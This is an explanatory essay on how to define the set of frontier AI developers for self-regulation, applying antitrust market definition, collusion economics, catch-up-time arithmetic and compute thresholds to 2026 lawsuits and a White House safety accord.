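# Defining the Frontier AI Market for Self-Regulation

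## What it means to define a market for self-regulation

Self-regulation means that companies in an industry write and enforce rules for their own conduct without a law compelling them to. In artificial intelligence (AI), the idea mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most advanced level. There is no agreed cutoff for "near", so there is no agreed count of frontier developers. The number matters because an agreement among a few firms may achieve little if firms outside it can do what the members have agreed not to do.

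In autumn 2026, two lawsuits and a safety accord each covered a different number of AI companies. On 18 September, paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*. At the end of that month, the same four companies, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls, described by Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 12 November, a coalition of nonprofits asked a California court to halt development at five companies, the original four and Meta, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). In May, the analyst Sexton (2026) had listed seven frontier models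 from seven developers in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, including Mistral of France and DeepSeek of China but not Nvidia.

### Shared practices and collective restraint

How much a missing company matters depends on what the others have promised. Shared safety practices are common tests, controls or audits that developers adopt without slowing down. The White House accord is an example. Its signatories agreed to form internal teams, hire external auditors and have board committees review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If a seventh developer stays out, auditors can still find faults at the six that signed. The public is less safe than if all seven had joined, but still gets some protection.

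Collective restraint is an agreement among developers to train or release more slowly, or to hold something back. A company that does this alone risks losing customers and staff to rivals. Huamani quotes a statement, signed by senior employees of several AI companies in July 2026, that acknowledges "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". An agreement relieves that pressure between members, but not the pressure from outsiders, meaning developers that are able to compete with the members but have not joined them. If six companies withhold a model that can break into computer networks and a seventh releases its own four months later, the six have delayed the release of such a model by four months and may have given up their lead to do so.

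Both kinds of promise appeared in a single exchange on 12 September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published an essay calling for the industry to coordinate on a slower pace. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed in a post that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also commit to independent evaluators with employee-like access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026) reproduces the post. OpenAI can let evaluators in regardless of what its rivals do, but it cannot pace the frontier by itself for long.

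The boundary is blurry. If an audit takes three months and must finish before release, it delays the release by three months, and a developer that skips it can release three months earlier. Which side of the boundary a measure falls on depends on how much of its benefit remains when a capable firm stays out, whatever the signatories call it.

### How competition authorities draw a market

Competition law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Before an authority can judge whether a merger would harm competition, it has to define the relevant market, meaning the products and sellers that constrain one another closely enough to be analysed together. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, a section of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, sets out the American method, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still cited the guidelines as current.

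The guidelines accept several kinds of evidence. An authority may show directly that the merging firms compete hard, or that some firm already exercises market power. It may also rely on what lawyers call practical indicia, such as whether the industry and the public treat the products as a class apart, whether making them takes unusual facilities, and whether they have distinct customers and prices. ("Frontier AI" would probably do rather well on some of these.) And it may use the hypothetical monopolist test, which runs as follows:

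1. Take a narrow group of products.
2. Imagine that one profit-seeking firm is the only present and future seller of everything in the group, while the terms of all products outside it stay as they are.
3. Ask whether that firm would impose a small but significant and lasting worsening of terms. For prices, authorities often use a rise of 5%.
4. If so many customers would leave that the rise would lose money, the group is too narrow. Add the products those customers would turn to, and ask again. The group is a market once the rise pays.

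Suppose companies A, B and C each sell a chatbot subscription for $20 a month, and serving one subscriber costs $8, leaving a profit of $12. A 5% increase raises the price to $21, so the profit on each remaining subscriber rises to $13. For simplicity, the monopolist in this example raises every price in the group at once, although under the guidelines a rise on one product is enough.

| Group under one owner | Subscribers before | Monthly profit before | Subscribers who leave the group | Monthly profit after | Does the rise pay? |
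|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 million | $72 million | 1.2 million | $62.4 million | No |
| A and B | 10 million | $120 million | 1 million | $117 million | No |
| A, B and C | 15 million | $180 million | 0.6 million | $187.2 million | Yes |

When A alone raises its price, many of its subscribers go to B or C. If the monopolist owns B as well, it keeps the subscribers who move from A to B and loses only those who go to C or elsewhere. If it also owns C, it loses only the people who give up on chatbots or find something quite different, so A, B and C form a market.

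If *s* is the price rise and *m* the profit margin, both as shares of the original price, the monopolist breaks even when it loses *s* / (*s* + *m*) of its sales. Economists call this the critical loss. Here it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60), or about 7.7% of subscribers. A and B together would lose 10%, which is too many, and the three together would lose 4%. High margins make the critical loss small, but they normally also mean that customers do not react much to price, so the predicted loss should be small too. The guidelines therefore warn against concluding from a small critical loss that software sellers hardly ever form a narrow market. They also treat the break-even calculation as informative, but not as a substitute for the test, which depends on what would maximise the monopolist's profit.

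None of this gives a market precise boundaries, and the guidelines say it need not have them. They also say that a narrow market and a broader one containing it can both be valid. Jonathan Jacobson, who traces the American guidelines from 1968 onwards, calls market definition "never even close to precise". He still credits the hypothetical monopolist test with decades of consistent method, though in his view that consistency seemed to end with the 2023 edition.

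Worse terms usually mean a higher price, but the guidelines also count a decline in quality or in "innovative effort". They allow terms to be compared with those that innovation would otherwise have brought in the future. On that reading, a joint slowdown in AI research worsens terms even if every product keeps improving. The subscribers who sued in September make a similar argument, objecting to progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce".

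### The test restated for restraint

One could apply the existing test to a slowdown without changing its wording. The result would show how far a group of developers could let their products fall behind before customers left, which would help determine whether members can afford the slowdown. It would not show whether the slowdown kept anything dangerous out of the world, because that depends mostly on suppliers outside the group. Market definition under the guidelines considers "solely" customers' ability and willingness to switch. Authorities consider the responses of other suppliers, including new entrants, at other stages of the analysis, and the test itself holds constant the terms of everything outside the group.

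The restated test therefore identifies the smallest group of developers whose joint slowdown would not be undone by firms outside the group. The procedure works the same way. It starts with the developers that could build the thing in question now, all of which are assumed to hold it back for a given period. If an outsider could reach the same level before the period ends, that outsider is added to the group and the test is repeated. The process ends when no outsider could get there in time.

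Suppose that only A and B from the example can build a model that finds and exploits software flaws without human help, and they agree to hold it back for twelve months. Company D, in another country, gives its models away and would need seven months to match that skill. D could release such a model before the twelve months end, so the agreement has to include D. Company E would need eighteen months, and C, which sells a cheap assistant that runs on an older model, would need two years. A, B and D are therefore enough for a twelve-month agreement. A twenty-month agreement would also need E, and one longer than two years would also need C.

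The two tests select different groups of companies from the same industry. C is in the market because customers of A and B would switch to it over a dollar a month, but it is irrelevant to a one-year hold because it cannot build the withheld model. D may be outside the market but still matter to the hold. The customers of A and B may be banks and hospitals whose strict rules about where their data goes would keep them from using D's models at any discount. But D's engineers can reproduce the dangerous skill, and someone who wants to attack a hospital does not care whether the hospital would buy from D.

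In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI held at least 80% of a generative AI chatbot market, according to AFP's *Musk's XAI Sues Apple, OpenAI Alleging Antitrust Violations*. If that figure is right, a slowdown by OpenAI alone would have affected most of that market. But xAI was developing a competing model, Grok, so even a share that large would not show that OpenAI could hold back the technology alone.

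The restated test is less precise than the original, and some of that imprecision is unavoidable. It depends on catch-up time, which is how long members can hold back before an outsider matches them, and the agreement itself partly determines that time. Followers that learn from the leaders' published work may slow down when the leaders do, while an outsider that picks up the members' impatient customers and researchers may speed up. The purpose of the restraint also matters. If members want a capability to exist nowhere, a single outsider that develops it defeats that purpose. If they want time to make their own systems safer, an outsider hurts them mainly by taking so much business that they abandon the pause, in which case the customers' test becomes relevant again.

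Both tests also assume that nobody cheats. A hypothetical monopolist cannot break a deal with itself, but A, B and D remain separate companies, each with a reason to restart early. Passing the restated test therefore shows only that a group is large enough to make restraint worthwhile. Whether its members could reach an agreement and keep to it depends on other factors, including industry concentration, which economists often measure with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. Agreement is also harder in a larger group, because each additional member is another company to persuade and monitor. So although a competition authority can use any market that passes its test, the smallest passing group is the most relevant one for restraint.

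### What a definition can measure

Nobody can directly observe how many months a company is from a capability it does not yet have, so definitions of the frontier rely on four kinds of things that people can observe.

Inputs are what a developer puts into a model. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Sexton likens this to counting how often the beads of an abacus move. Outputs are what the finished model can do, which researchers measure with benchmarks, standard sets of scored tasks or questions. Reach is how many users a model has or how much revenue it earns. Access is who can obtain the model itself. A developer of an open-weight model lets others download, run and modify its trained parameters, while a closed developer keeps the parameters on its own servers and sells the use of them.

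Reach is close to what a competition authority wants to know, but it is the least useful measure of whether an outsider could reproduce a capability. Outputs show what a company can do today. Inputs give some idea of what it could do next, since a developer with the means for a very large training run can start another. Access affects how many outsiders are relevant, because once a capable model is open, they include anyone with the hardware to run and modify it.

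Ease of measurement and relevance favour different criteria. The legal paper *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions with several layers of proxies tend to drift from their purpose. Yet a developer can estimate compute before training starts, while it generally cannot measure capability until training is over. That is a serious point in favour of compute if the promise is not to train something, because the parties have to know in advance what the promise covers. The same paper considers user numbers a useful supplement, but usually too weak an indicator of risk to use alone.

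The definition also needs a cut-off above which a developer counts, either fixed (absolute) or moving with the leader (relative). Toner and Fist, summarising expert workshops on how to regulate frontier AI, separate a "thin" frontier of models with unprecedented capabilities or scale from a "thicker" one that also includes models somewhat behind. Both move as the field advances, and Toner and Fist think a moving definition is more feasible for regulation than a fixed threshold of riskiness, which would eventually include models far behind the state of the art. If the aim is restraint, the thin frontier covers the developers with something to hold back but leaves out those close enough to overtake them. A twelve-month hold would have to cover developers up to roughly twelve months behind the leader.

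### The twenty developers

Counts under different definitions are comparable only if every definition faces the same candidates. Otherwise a count of four and a count of ten might differ because one person never thought to check the Chinese companies. Twenty developers make up the common field:

- **United States:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.
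- **France and Canada:** Mistral and Cohere.
- **China:** DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei.

The twenty companies are candidates, not necessarily frontier developers. The group includes every company on the 2026 lists and is deliberately larger than any one of those lists, so that a definition can exclude companies as well as admit them. Most legal definitions classify models, but companies sign agreements, so a developer qualifies if at least one of its models does. Musk's AI business counts once, although it appears as SpaceXAI in the subscribers' lawsuit, SpaceX in the White House's account of the accord and SpaceXSI in the nonprofits' announcement.

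## How a list of firms becomes a verdict on restraint

A group of developers can be large enough to make a slowdown worthwhile and still fail to keep to it. Economists have studied such failures for decades, mostly among firms that fix prices. Their work provides two ways to judge a list of firms, by how many there are and by how unequal they are. Catch-up time is a third, and it depends on which firms are missing from the list.

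### Patience and the number of firms

Suppose *n* equal firms exercise restraint that is worth *V* to them jointly in every period. In a price cartel, *V* is the extra profit from high prices. For AI developers, it might include the money they save by training fewer large models. Each firm gets *V*/*n* per period while cooperation lasts. A firm that defects takes all of *V* once, after which cooperation ends for good and *V* falls to zero.

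How tempting this is depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one dollar in the next period. A firm that keeps to the agreement expects *V*/*n* now, δ*V*/*n* in the next period, δ²*V*/*n* in the one after that, and so on, which adds up to *V* / (*n*(1 − δ)). Defecting brings in *V*. Restraint therefore holds only if

δ ≥ (*n* − 1) / *n*.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) derived this condition for the European Commission to show when firms could keep prices high without an explicit agreement. The four AI companies that chatbot users sued in September 2026 would need a discount factor of at least 0.75, the six signatories of the White House accord 0.83, and all twenty developers 0.95. The threshold rises with the size of the group because each firm has a smaller share to lose and can take more business from its rivals.

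A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to an interest rate of 5.3% per period. This may require less patience than it sounds, because a period lasts only as long as the other members need to notice a defection and respond. The highest interest rate per period at which *n* firms pass the test is 1/(*n* − 1). At an annual interest rate of 10%, up to eleven firms pass if the response takes a year. A six-month response raises the limit to twenty-one firms, and a two-year response lowers it to five.

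Members may also expect the arrangement to end for reasons other than cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues consider an outside innovator that has a chance ρ of wiping out the members' business in any period, which reduces the effective discount factor to (1 − ρ)δ. If ρ is 20% a year, the limit of eleven firms drops to three. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that antitrust authorities have less reason to worry about collusion in innovative markets. By the same reasoning, self-restraint among AI developers is less likely to last. And if a single defection could win a permanent lead, the threat of ending cooperation would not deter the defector, and no group of two or more firms would pass the test.

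### Why a fifth firm stays out

Firms that can sign binding contracts do not need to rely on patience, but they may still decline to sign. In 1973 the economist Reinhard Selten, in *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition*, isolated this problem by assuming that no firm can break an agreement once it has joined. His model has three stages:

1. Each of *n* identical firms decides whether to take part in cartel talks, without knowing what the others will decide.
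2. Those taking part propose limits on how much each may sell. The limits bind a group only if every member has proposed the same ones.
3. All firms, inside and outside the cartel, choose how much to sell.

Selten picked units in which the profit on each item sold equals 1 minus the industry's total output. If every firm joins, the cartel does best by selling 1/2 in total. It then earns 1/2 per item and 1/4 overall, so each of the *n* members gets 1/(4*n*). If one firm stays out while the others still limit their total to 1/2, the outsider does best by selling 1/4. This lowers the profit per item to 1/4, so the outsider earns 1/16. A firm therefore earns at least as much by joining as by staying out if 1/(4*n*) is at least 1/16, which is true up to *n* = 4.

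The title of Selten's paper ends "where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many". In his solution, when there are five firms, each joins the talks with a probability of about 53%. A cartel that raises its members' profits forms about 22% of the time, usually with four members and one outsider. With six firms, such a cartel forms about 1% of the time.

| Firms | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint | Highest interest rate per period | Chance of an effective cartel in Selten's model |
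|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 33% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 25% | 22% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 20% | 1.3% |
| 9 | 0.89 | 12.5% | 0.09% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 5.3% | under 0.01% |

An AI developer outside a slowdown would be in a similar position to Selten's outsider. It could sell to customers who want something newer while the members bore the cost of waiting. The number five deserves less weight, because it comes from straight-line demand and cost curves. Selten expected other curves to give a fairly sharp dividing line too, though possibly at a different number.

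The sudden drop at five also depends on treating all firms alike. The five-firm game has another stable outcome, in which four firms form a cartel and earn 0.0312 each while the fifth stays out and earns 0.0625. All five do better than in Selten's solution, where each expects 0.0304. Selten excluded the four-firm cartel because identical firms have no obvious way to settle which of them gets to stay out and earn more. AI developers are not identical, and if one has already refused to join, that may settle the question for the rest. The other four could then profit from their agreement, although if it were meant to restrain a dangerous capability, the outsider might defeat its purpose.

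### Laboratory markets

Experimenters have tested how the number of firms affects collusion by paying people to act as firms. In the usual design, each participant repeatedly chooses a quantity to sell, and a larger total lowers the price. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, ran such markets with two to five firms. They found some collusion with two firms. With three, output tended to settle at the Nash equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing its own quantity alone. With four or five, the firms never colluded and typically produced at least the equilibrium quantity in total.

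That puts the dividing line lower than Selten did, but these participants could not bind themselves to quotas. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with two new experiments involving 368 participants. Collusion declined from two firms to three, and again from three to four. More time did little to help larger groups collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth replicated with two firms an earlier finding that play slowly became more collusive over 1,200 periods, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive.

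Adding a firm to one of these games also changes what every firm can earn. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (Hanaki and Masiliūnas, 2021) separates this effect from the difficulty of coordinating more firms. It uses the Friedman index, which divides a firm's gain from joint collusion by the further gain it could make by cheating on the others. In the standard game, the index falls from 0.89 with two firms to 0.64 with four, so firms in the larger group have less reason to cooperate even if coordination is no harder.

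Hanaki and Masiliūnas ran the standard game with 96 people, in markets of two or four. Another 264 people played an adjusted version that kept the index at 0.64 in markets of two, three or four. Everyone played 20 rounds with the same partners. The smaller markets colluded more in the standard game, but in the adjusted one the number of firms had no effect on average output or profit. Small markets did vary more, with both more collusive and more competitive choices.

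This weakens any verdict based only on the number of firms. A seventh AI developer makes restraint harder if it reduces what the other six gain from restraint. Otherwise, it may make little difference. But the experiment included at most four firms, so it does not rule out that coordination itself becomes a problem among ten or twenty.

*Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) found that letting participants in price-setting markets communicate raised profits whatever the number of firms, although the gain did not rise or fall steadily with that number. The heads of AI companies already publicly discuss slowing down, so experiments with participants who can't communicate probably understate how well four or five developers could coordinate, if the law allows them to try.

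### Concentration

A count gives a company with half the market the same weight as one with a twentieth. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) gives large firms more weight by squaring the shares. For five firms with 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of a market:

50² + 20² + 15² + 10² + 5² = 2,500 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 3,250.

Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms, which here is about 3.1. The five firms are therefore about as concentrated as three firms of equal size. If all five were equal in size, the HHI would be 2,000 and the effective number would be 5.

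The 2023 Merger Guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated if its HHI exceeds 1,800, an effective number of about 5.6 firms. A market of five equal firms is therefore highly concentrated, while one of six, with an HHI of 1,667, is not. Under the guidelines, a merger in a highly concentrated market is presumed harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points. One reason merger authorities worry about concentration is that it makes coordination between firms easier, so a high HHI may be a good sign for restraint.

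The HHI may also mislead. *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies and Olczak, 2008) describes it as conventional wisdom that collusion is more likely when firms are few and when they are similar. But the HHI rises both when firms become fewer and when they become less similar. For 3.1 equal firms, the repeated-game condition would require a discount factor of about 0.68. Yet Ivaldi and colleagues show that a firm with a share *s* of the joint profit needs a discount factor of 1 − *s*, because it gives up only that share by defecting. The firm with 5% therefore needs 0.95, as it would in a market of twenty equal firms.

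That calculation assumes that the smallest firm could immediately serve the whole market. If its capacity is limited, it is less tempted to defect. Suppose each of the five firms can serve only a fifth more customers than it has now. Under a result that Ivaldi and colleagues report for firms with limited capacity, the threshold would be only 0.5 for all five, because a defector could take few customers from the others and would still lose from a price war.

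Either case could apply to AI. A small company that sells access to its model needs more chips as it gains users, so it cannot replace the market leader in a month. A company that publishes its model's parameters relies on whoever downloads them to supply the hardware, so its own capacity hardly limits how far the model spreads. It also gives up much of the revenue, so its motive for defecting is harder to infer from market shares.

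Large firms can also be difficult members. Ivaldi and colleagues find that a company with lower costs or a better product gains more by undercutting its rivals and has less to fear from their retaliation. It may insist on a larger share as a condition of joining, but every concession gives the smaller firms less reason to stay.

Somebody first has to decide what the shares measure. For an agreement to limit training runs, the relevant shares would be of the computing power available for training. Shares of chatbot users are of little use here, because a company with few users may have plenty of computing power.

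### Catch-up time

Number and concentration describe the members. To see how long they can hold back, suppose that an outsider is *L* months behind them and that everyone normally advances at the same speed. The members slow to a fraction *s* of that speed while the outsider continues as before. After *t* months the outsider has made *t* months of progress and the members *st*, so the remaining gap is *L* − (1 − *s*)*t*. The outsider draws level when the gap reaches zero, after

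*L* / (1 − *s*) months.

If members have a four-month lead and slow to half speed, non-members working at full speed catch up in eight months. They catch up in four months if members stop completely, and in sixteen if members continue at three-quarters speed.

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but does not delay the technology any further. If the members work at half speed, the outsider catches up after eight months, when the members have made four months of progress instead of eight. At three-quarters speed, the members have made twelve months of progress instead of sixteen when the outsider catches up. The delay is four months in both cases, equal to the original lead. If the outsider continues at full speed, the members cannot delay the frontier by more than *L* months, however they spread the slowdown.

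The formula also shows which developers an agreement has to include. For members to stay at half speed for a year without anyone catching up, the agreement must include every developer less than six months behind them, or less than twelve months behind for a complete stop. Measured lags for open-weight models provide one estimate of *L*, although the lag between released models can differ from the lag between models that companies have trained but not released.

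However, outsiders may not keep a constant pace, particularly if they learn from the leaders by reading their papers, hiring their staff, or training models on their output (distillation). An outsider that advances at *p* times the normal speed catches up after *L* / (*p* − *s*) months. If it has relied on the leaders' new models for part of its progress and slows to *p* = 0.75 when they slow down, it takes sixteen months to catch up instead of eight. If *p* falls as low as *s*, it never catches up.

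An outsider can also catch up sooner by learning from the members. Repeating a known result is usually easier than finding it, and when members slow down, others have more time to copy their existing releases. With *p* = 1.25, the outsider needs only 5.3 months. Copying alone should bring it no further than level with the leaders, so an outsider that depends on them may stall once it has caught up. If it does its own research, it will probably pass them.

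The members' choice of what to hold back therefore affects *p* as well as *s*. If they keep training but release nothing, outsiders have less to copy and the members keep their private lead. The public frontier then depends on when an outsider releases its own version. If the members keep selling their best models but train new ones more slowly, outsiders can keep learning from the models on sale throughout the slowdown.

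### A race without an agreement

What members stand to lose when an agreement collapses depends on the race that follows. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race among *n* teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. If its safety level is 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

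A team can gain a lot by cutting corners when μ is low, but skill matters more when μ is high. The teams' level of enmity, *e*, runs from 0, where they do not mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero once μ is at least *en*. With μ and the enmity *e* both set to 1, the probability is 50% for two teams, 75% for four and 83% for six. These figures match the discount factors above only by coincidence. Halving the enmity among four teams cuts the probability from 75% to 50%, as much as removing two of the teams would. The percentages depend on chosen parameters and are not forecasts, but in this model enmity can matter as much as the number of teams.

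Adding teams can raise or lower the risk of disaster. Suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and *e* is 0.5. Going from two teams to five then raises the probability of disaster from 56% to 72% if μ is 1, but lowers it from 3% to about 1.3% if μ is 5. At the higher μ, only teams with low capability cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Armstrong and colleagues still think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations. They recommend mergers as the most useful way to change the number of teams, though a competition authority would probably disagree.

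Armstrong and colleagues also find that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to take more risks. This complicates any agreement that relies on monitoring, since inspectors who check whether a developer has kept its promise may also learn how far it has progressed. Inspectors could in principle confirm that a training run stayed under a limit without disclosing the results to competitors. But secrecy can also make trust harder to build, as the paper notes.

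### Hidden cheating and safety motives

In the basic repeated game, everyone sees a defection when the period ends. If a developer can hide a training run for three periods, it collects the full prize three times before the others respond. For four firms, the lowest discount factor that sustains restraint then rises from 0.75 to its cube root, 0.91.

False alarms can also end cooperation. A rival that suddenly releases a much better model may have broken the agreement, or it may have found a better method while keeping to it. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a market in which a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether customers have disappeared or a competitor has undercut it. If members respond by ending cooperation permanently, two firms cannot sustain it once the chance of customers disappearing exceeds 50% per period, no matter how patient the firms are. The same algebra gives a limit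 of 1/*n* for *n* firms, or 25% for four, 17% for six and 5% for twenty. A temporary breakdown is better than a permanent one if it lasts just long enough to make cheating unprofitable. Members cannot ignore every suspicious event, because cheats could then blame bad luck.

Safety motives change the payoffs. In the basic condition, members divide a fixed benefit from restraint, but the benefit each gets from a lower risk of disaster does not shrink when another company joins. Suppose each member values avoiding a race at a tenth of *V* per period, in addition to its share of *V*, and loses that benefit as soon as it defects. The lowest discount factor that sustains restraint then falls by 0.1 for every group size, to 0.65 for four firms, 0.73 for six and 0.85 for twenty. The highest interest rate that sustains it rises from 33% to about 54% per period for four firms, and from 5.3% to about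 18% for twenty.

Concern about safety can also make restraint harder. A developer that trusts its own precautions more than its rivals' may believe the world is safer if it gets there first, a belief close to enmity in the race model. If that belief raises the value of defection from *V* to 1.2*V*, four equal firms need a discount factor of 0.79, almost as high as the 0.80 that five firms would need without it.

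## Defining the frontier by training compute

Laws on advanced AI mostly identify frontier developers by training compute. Lawmakers set a threshold, measured in operations, and a company that uses more than that to train a model has to follow extra rules. An agreement among developers could use the same threshold. How many companies it covered would depend on where the threshold was set and on estimates of training compute, because the largest developers rarely publish how much they use.

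### Counting the operations

A language model learns from text split into short pieces called tokens. Each token takes about six operations per parameter. Running the model forwards takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes another four. This gives a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

In 2025 DeepSeek released a model called R1-0528, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Its pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, covered about 15 trillion tokens, according to the forum discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead*. Pretraining therefore took

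6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centres. When a developer does not publish the number of parameters or tokens, Epoch's researchers can start from the hardware instead. They multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the utilisation, which is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. Epoch AI's *Estimation* works this through for ImageGPT, an image model from 2020 that needed about 2,500 days of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip:

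2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (125 × 10¹²) operations per second × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The 0.3 is an assumption. Large training runs typically reach 30–50% utilisation, and at 50% the result would be 1.35 × 10²².

When a company publishes neither kind of detail, Epoch infers a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They also make the definition partly circular, because a compute cut-off applied to a model estimated this way is in effect a cut-off on benchmark scores.

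Epoch expects the figures in its database to be right within a factor of 3 if it grades them "confident", 10 if "likely" and 31 if "speculative". The true value behind a "likely" estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ could therefore be anywhere from 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶, a range that includes both of the cut-offs lawmakers use most.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can change this threshold. California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP in their frontier AI laws, which place heavier duties on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, also used 10²⁶.

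*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a training compute threshold as a trigger for reporting and testing models that may be dangerous. A developer can estimate a training run's compute in advance, so it knows whether the rules will apply before it buys any chips.

A compute cut-off also exempts small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Amodei has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, cost "a few $10M's" to train, and Epoch AI estimates that the training used 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore probably cost around $10 million at the time, more than most university laboratories and start-ups can afford.

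This exemption shrinks every year. AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, a $10 million training run would cost about $4.5 million two years later. The leaders spend far more. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

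### Fixed and moving cut-offs

A relative cut-off changes as leading models use more training compute. Epoch AI's *Large-scale AI models* counts a model as frontier if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) consider a threshold at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, which a regulator could reset every three months.

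According to Epoch's trend data, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a developer whose largest run is a tenth of the leader's is about 17 months behind in compute. A twelve-month hold would require setting the threshold at one fifth of the largest run.

The largest training run that Epoch knew of in September 2026 was still the one for Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and which xAI released in 2025. One tenth of that compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, between the European and American cut-offs. The American cut-off of 10²⁶ is one fifth of Grok 4's compute, or one year behind it if frontier training runs grow fivefold a year. But if they kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, unpublished runs are now much larger, and the American cut-off is more than two years behind the largest.

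A moving cut-off requires knowing the size of the leader's largest training run, which the leader may not want to disclose. One unusually large run can also remove other companies from the frontier even if they have changed nothing. If SpaceXAI trained a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, a cut-off at one tenth of the largest run would rise to 10²⁷ FLOP, and no other developer has a known run that large. SpaceXAI would then be the only frontier developer and would have no other company to make an agreement with.

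During a joint pause, the compute threshold would stop moving. Outsiders that kept training would cross it one by one, which would show members whom they needed to invite next. But members would find out only after the outsiders had trained the models, and only if the outsiders disclosed the compute.

### Counts and forecasts

By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It believed another 22 were below that threshold but could not rule them out. Kumar and Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), used Epoch's data to forecast how the number would grow. They assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that developers would use 40% of it to train models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this compute between large and small models in the proportions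 seen from 2017 to 2023.

| Models counted | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, in total | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, in total | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

These are median forecasts from April 2025, with 90% intervals in brackets. The total number of models above each fixed compute threshold grows faster every year, while the number near the largest training run stays at 14 to 16 a year. Kumar and Manning suggest that regulators may like this stability, but say the choice of threshold also depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to other models.

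Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. For the start of 2030, it projected 235, with 61 and 528 in the same two scenarios. The 2027 projection is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts rely on the same database, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

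The data for 2025 fit the forecasts reasonably well. By the middle of the year there were 33 models above 10²⁵, on course for 45 by the end. Above 10²⁶, Epoch's published estimates include Grok-3, Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. These three models put the count at the bottom of the forecast range, although companies had probably trained others without publishing enough information for an estimate.

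The forecasts for 2026 are hard to check because Epoch's largest known run still dates from 2025. Kumar and Manning expected two models above 10²⁷ by the end of 2026, with a range from zero to five. No model is known to have passed that threshold, which is consistent with their range but also with several companies having passed it without disclosing it.

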